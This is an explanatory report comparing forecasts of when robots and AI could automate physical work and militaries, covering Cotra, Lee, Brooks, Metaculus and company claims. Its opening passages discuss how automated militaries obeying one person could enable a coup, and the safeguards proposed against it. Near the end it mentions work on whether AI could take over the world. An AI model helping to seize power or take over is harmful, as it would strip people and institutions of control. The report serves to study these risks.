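Legislatures and senior officers could refuse to buy machines that obey one person. Davidson expects many people to warn of the danger, but he thinks leaders could dismiss it as hypothetical if a foreign rival were automating its own forces. A leader could also argue that weapons have always followed orders and that the commander-in-chief is entitled to give them. Whistleblowers would have fewer chances to expose a plot if AI let one person carry it out without human accomplices.

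Forethought's proposed safeguards include training military AI to refuse illegal orders, buying it from several independent suppliers, and making sure no single person commands enough machines for a coup. Davidson thinks well-designed machines could resist a coup more reliably than people, whose loyalties can change in a political crisis. Whether automating an army makes a coup easier therefore depends on whose orders the machines follow and who can change their software.

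Foreign governments might intervene against a coup, but Davidson considers this one of the weaker objections. Such governments have rarely managed to reverse coups even in weak countries, and they would be far more cautious with a nuclear power. He is more reassured that power is widely distributed today and that the people who hold it have good reasons to stop anyone from taking it. He thinks a successful coup by a tiny group in the United States is unlikely, but he isn't confident that the chance is below 1%.

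### Which jobs machines could take over first

Supply runs near the front are the clearest example of a military job that machines can take over before they can do general physical labour. People can load the robot somewhere safe and unload it at the other end, so it only has to drive. Watching open ground and firing from a fixed position also require little handling of objects. Doing that job without a human operator would require much better judgement about whom to shoot, but hardly any more dexterity. AI could also do most intelligence analysis and staff planning before robots have good hands, although governments may still want people to make the final decisions.

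Robots probably can't repair equipment, treat the wounded, search buildings or handle prisoners until they master general manipulation, because these tasks require most of the same skills in worse conditions. Armed forces can avoid some of this work by discarding cheap robots instead of mending them, but then factories have to replace the losses. A force that didn't care about civilians could also destroy a building instead of searching it, which is technically much easier.

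An army with no people would therefore need robots about as capable as those that could run an automated economy, and able to work under attack. A force that only had to seize a capital while most soldiers stood aside could be much smaller and less skilled, so it could become possible years earlier.

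## Why forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts for the automation of physical work range from less than two years to never, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave one of the more optimistic forecasts. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* includes it alongside a much more pessimistic one from Rodney Brooks. Brooks repeats a related forecast about robot hands in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) predicted when an event would happen, and Timothy B. Lee later made his own prediction for the same event. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions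 from nearly 2,000 people.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2025 | General-purpose humanoids, on Scientific American's reading | "a few-years-away problem" |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robot hands in practical use stop being "pathetic" compared with human hands | After 2036 |
| Brooks, September 2025 | First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away |
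| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within five years, more likely than not within ten |
| Lee, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system, with no robotic task | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system, including a robotic task | Median November 2030 |
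| Gajewski, December 2026 | A robot that can assemble copies of itself | Less than two years away |

### Different events

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, reasons that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, existing AI will be able to combine them into complex jobs, according to The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times. This assumes that robot controllers improve as language models recently have. Even then, assembling a robot from delivered parts is only one job, separate from making the motors and chips, mining the copper or repairing the factory. His prediction could come true by 2028 even if self-sufficient AI is still fifty years away.

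He and Brooks could also both be right, because a robot that builds a copy of itself in a laboratory needn't make a profit. Brooks bases his September 2025 forecast on what he calls his third law of robotics, a rule of thumb that robots need at least ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they are dependable and affordable. He thinks no laboratory has come close to demonstrating real dexterity, so the ten years haven't started.

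This forecast will be hard to score because it depends on what counts as minimal dexterity. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018. Brooks says they did real work, and one ran for 35,236 hours, so he must now mean something more dexterous than those. Xiaomi's nut-fitting robot might qualify if it saves more money than it costs. In his forecast about hands, Brooks also says that practical dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic beside a person's.

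"Automated" can mean very different things, as Cotra's newer definitions show. She calls machines adequate in an industry once they can produce anything without people. Farming hasn't reached that point, because yields would fall to zero without people, though removing all the machinery would probably also cut them by well over 90%. Machines reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

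Planned Obsolescence applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies built enough robots and other machinery for AI to operate.

Credible dated forecasts for armed forces are harder to find. Cotra expects every country to depend on an entirely automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not by early 2036, so fully automated militaries would come later than that milestone.

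### General AI with and without robots

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leave out most physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, defines AGI by performance in mainly non-physical jobs. Its dates for AGI are therefore not forecasts of when robots will do manual work.

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system includes a robotic task, assembling a detailed model car from instructions. In late October 2026, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was about three years later than for the "weakly general" system, but robotics may not explain all of that gap, because the general system also has to pass other, harder tests. Building one model car is much easier than general manipulation, so a robot could pass the task and still be unable to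 replace a pump.

These forecasts have become earlier and narrower. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of January 2032, with the middle half running from July 2027 to April 2043. Over the next 22 months, forecasters moved the median 14 months earlier and the late end of that range six and a half years earlier.

Few Metaculus forecasters seem to expect an industrial explosion soon after AGI. The site's median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, though only 35 people had answered the question. At that rate output doubles in about ten years, whereas Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Binder measures physical production rather than GDP. Still, someone who read only the AGI date could easily overestimate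 how fast these forecasters expect physical change to be.

### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, self-sufficient AI, so their forecasts contradict each other. Cotra gives it a better than even chance by early 2036, while Lee gives it less than a one in ten chance by the mid-2040s.

Cotra and Lee disagree more about whether a shortage of bodies will hold AI back than about how clever it will become. In a tweet they discuss in their conversation, Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubted that it would have enough bodies to control. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger obstacle, so she expects better AI to make existing bodies much more useful.

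Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern as desk work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with methods designed for each. Later, training on a very broad range of data automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She thinks broad training will also produce robots that can work in mines, build power plants and cope with surprises. She also expects that once AI has taken over AI research, it will need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including how to operate a robot. Her forecast for physical work therefore relies partly on AI improving itself.

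Experiments in 2026 offer some support for the idea that progress in language models carries over to robots. They make Scientific American's 2025 comparison of language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land look too pessimistic. GPT-6 Astra, which was not designed to control robots, is good at putting a block into a bowl but poor at fitting a puzzle piece into its recess. Its understanding of a scene therefore seems to carry over better than the precise control needed when objects touch.

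Lee's doubts about reliability come partly from a forecast he got wrong. About six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, bring people lunch at George Mason University. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back, rather than the lack of a technological breakthrough.

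Lee points out that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long 99.99% would take. Cotra thinks driverless cars, like humanoids, were limited mainly by their brains. If she is right, better general AI could shorten that kind of delay for robots. It would help less with another of his examples, a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

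Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the industry is lightly regulated, quick to try new technology and able to take over the work of slow suppliers. These are good reasons to expect demand for robots, but building them also takes time. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots.

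In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider production separately from capability by assuming that robots can already do most manual tasks. They expect nearly unlimited demand for a machine that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost. Starship's robots do only part of a courier's job, so they don't contradict this expectation, but they show that a working robot can spread slowly if it saves too little money.

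### When the clock starts

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate from yearly doubling if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee said that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has begun, but that robots also have to be cheap to repair. Their views on production are therefore closer than one would expect from their dates.

If makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026, double production every year and lose none to wear, the total would pass 5 million in 2032, 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040. Yearly doubling would therefore reach the numbers Lee has in mind in 10 to 14 years, which is within his own estimate.

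Much of the disagreement is about when humanoid robots will have good enough bodies and how many robots an AI civilisation needs. If today's bodies are good enough and 5 million robots would do, they could exist by 2032. If a good enough prototype is still ten years away and 100 million robots are necessary, they would take about twenty years, the shortest timeline Lee finds plausible. Cotra says she and Lee can't agree on whether a trend has started because they can't agree on whether existing humanoids count.

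Cotra's forecast also covers a route that doesn't depend on mass-producing ordinary robots. She can imagine superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find some solution, but that the solution might need technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build airliners, but they are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird.

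This means they could still disagree even if they came to agree about robots, and that someone who expects ordinary robots to improve slowly could still accept Cotra's date.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee both said that over the next two or three years they would watch the capabilities of humanoid robots and the number produced. Cotra wants to see one graph of improvements in robot hands and another of humanoid production. She would push her date for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

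Lee and Cotra disagree about what specialised robots would show. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role that was hard to automate. Cotra would count any machine, humanoid or not, as progress if it took over more of the work of producing AI. She wants someone to map the supply chain for AI and track how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

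Cotra would reconsider if progress stagnated, but Figure's home trials and AgiBot's gains from more data are evidence that it hasn't. The result of Lee's test is less clear. IDC counted more than five times as many humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but few of the robots do ordinary work. The increase shows that factories can raise production quickly, though it is weak evidence that humanoids are becoming cheap and durable enough to replace workers.

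### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has done more than most forecasters to check his own record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Most of Brooks's open predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so slow progress can't prove them wrong. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but still expects to mark them as not wrong when the years arrive. His record is therefore good evidence that many companies promised too much, but weaker evidence that he can predict when a technology will arrive.

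He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He now forecasts that hands will remain pathetic beyond 2036, which is more than halfway through that period. He seems to have become more pessimistic, unless the two forecasts use different standards for dexterity.

Brooks also decides what counts as success. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for technology that appears to have arrived but differs from what companies promised. For example, he doesn't consider Waymo's taxis driverless, because remote staff can tell them what to do. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already offers this in the ordinary sense of "driverless", which would make him at least six years too pessimistic, but the prediction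 is still open under his stricter definition.

He sometimes accepts a reading that makes his predictions more likely to fail. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he agreed to count services like Waymo's. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

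In mid-2026 Brooks declared two of his robotics predictions correct, eighteen months before their deadline. He had said that before 2028 robots would not give elderly people several kinds of physical help or carry parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door, and he had seen no solid demonstration of either. Today's food-delivery robots need at least three people for each delivery: one to load the food, a customer to take it out and a remote operator in case of trouble.

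Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets. Within months, Figure ran trials in 30 real homes. The trials were a large step towards the demonstration Brooks said was missing, though they didn't establish that the robots could manage stairs or narrow gaps in most homes. Their timing also fit his 2018 prediction that such a demonstration would come no earlier than 2026.

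### Promises and interests

Companies that sell robots have often been far too optimistic. Elon Musk told Tesla staff in March 2025 that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, although that figure may leave out robots it kept for its own use.

Brooks quotes another humanoid company's chief executive, who predicted that the robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Even if every new robot went to an American home, shipments would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year from 50,000 in 2026 until the end of 2030. Brooks says no technology has ever come close to spreading that fast. Humanoid shipments grew faster than that in the past year, but from a very small base, and IDC's forecast for 2030 is far below the number needed.

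Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, a company making 50,000 robots a year would need about 17 years to reach 13 million a year.

Pessimists have made large mistakes too. Benjie Holson greatly underestimated how quickly robots would progress on the events in his Humanoid Olympic Games, so robots don't always take longer than people expect.

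Many of these forecasters have a financial interest in the answer. Huang sells chips for training and running robots, while Gajewski and Musk develop the robots themselves. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it bothers making them when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. He reported this in September 2025, so the investors' forecast can be checked in September 2027.

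Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which makers of humanoid robots called their own industry overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready. Even these statements may be partly self-interested, since a company that expects to miss its deadlines has reason to lower expectations.

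Cotra and Lee have less obvious financial stakes, but their work may influence which possibilities they take seriously. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world. She cares when AI could become self-sufficient because an AI that killed everyone before then would also destroy itself, so even a small chance of an early date matters for her work. Lee has spent years reporting on driverless cars and delivery robots, most of which arrived later than their makers promised.
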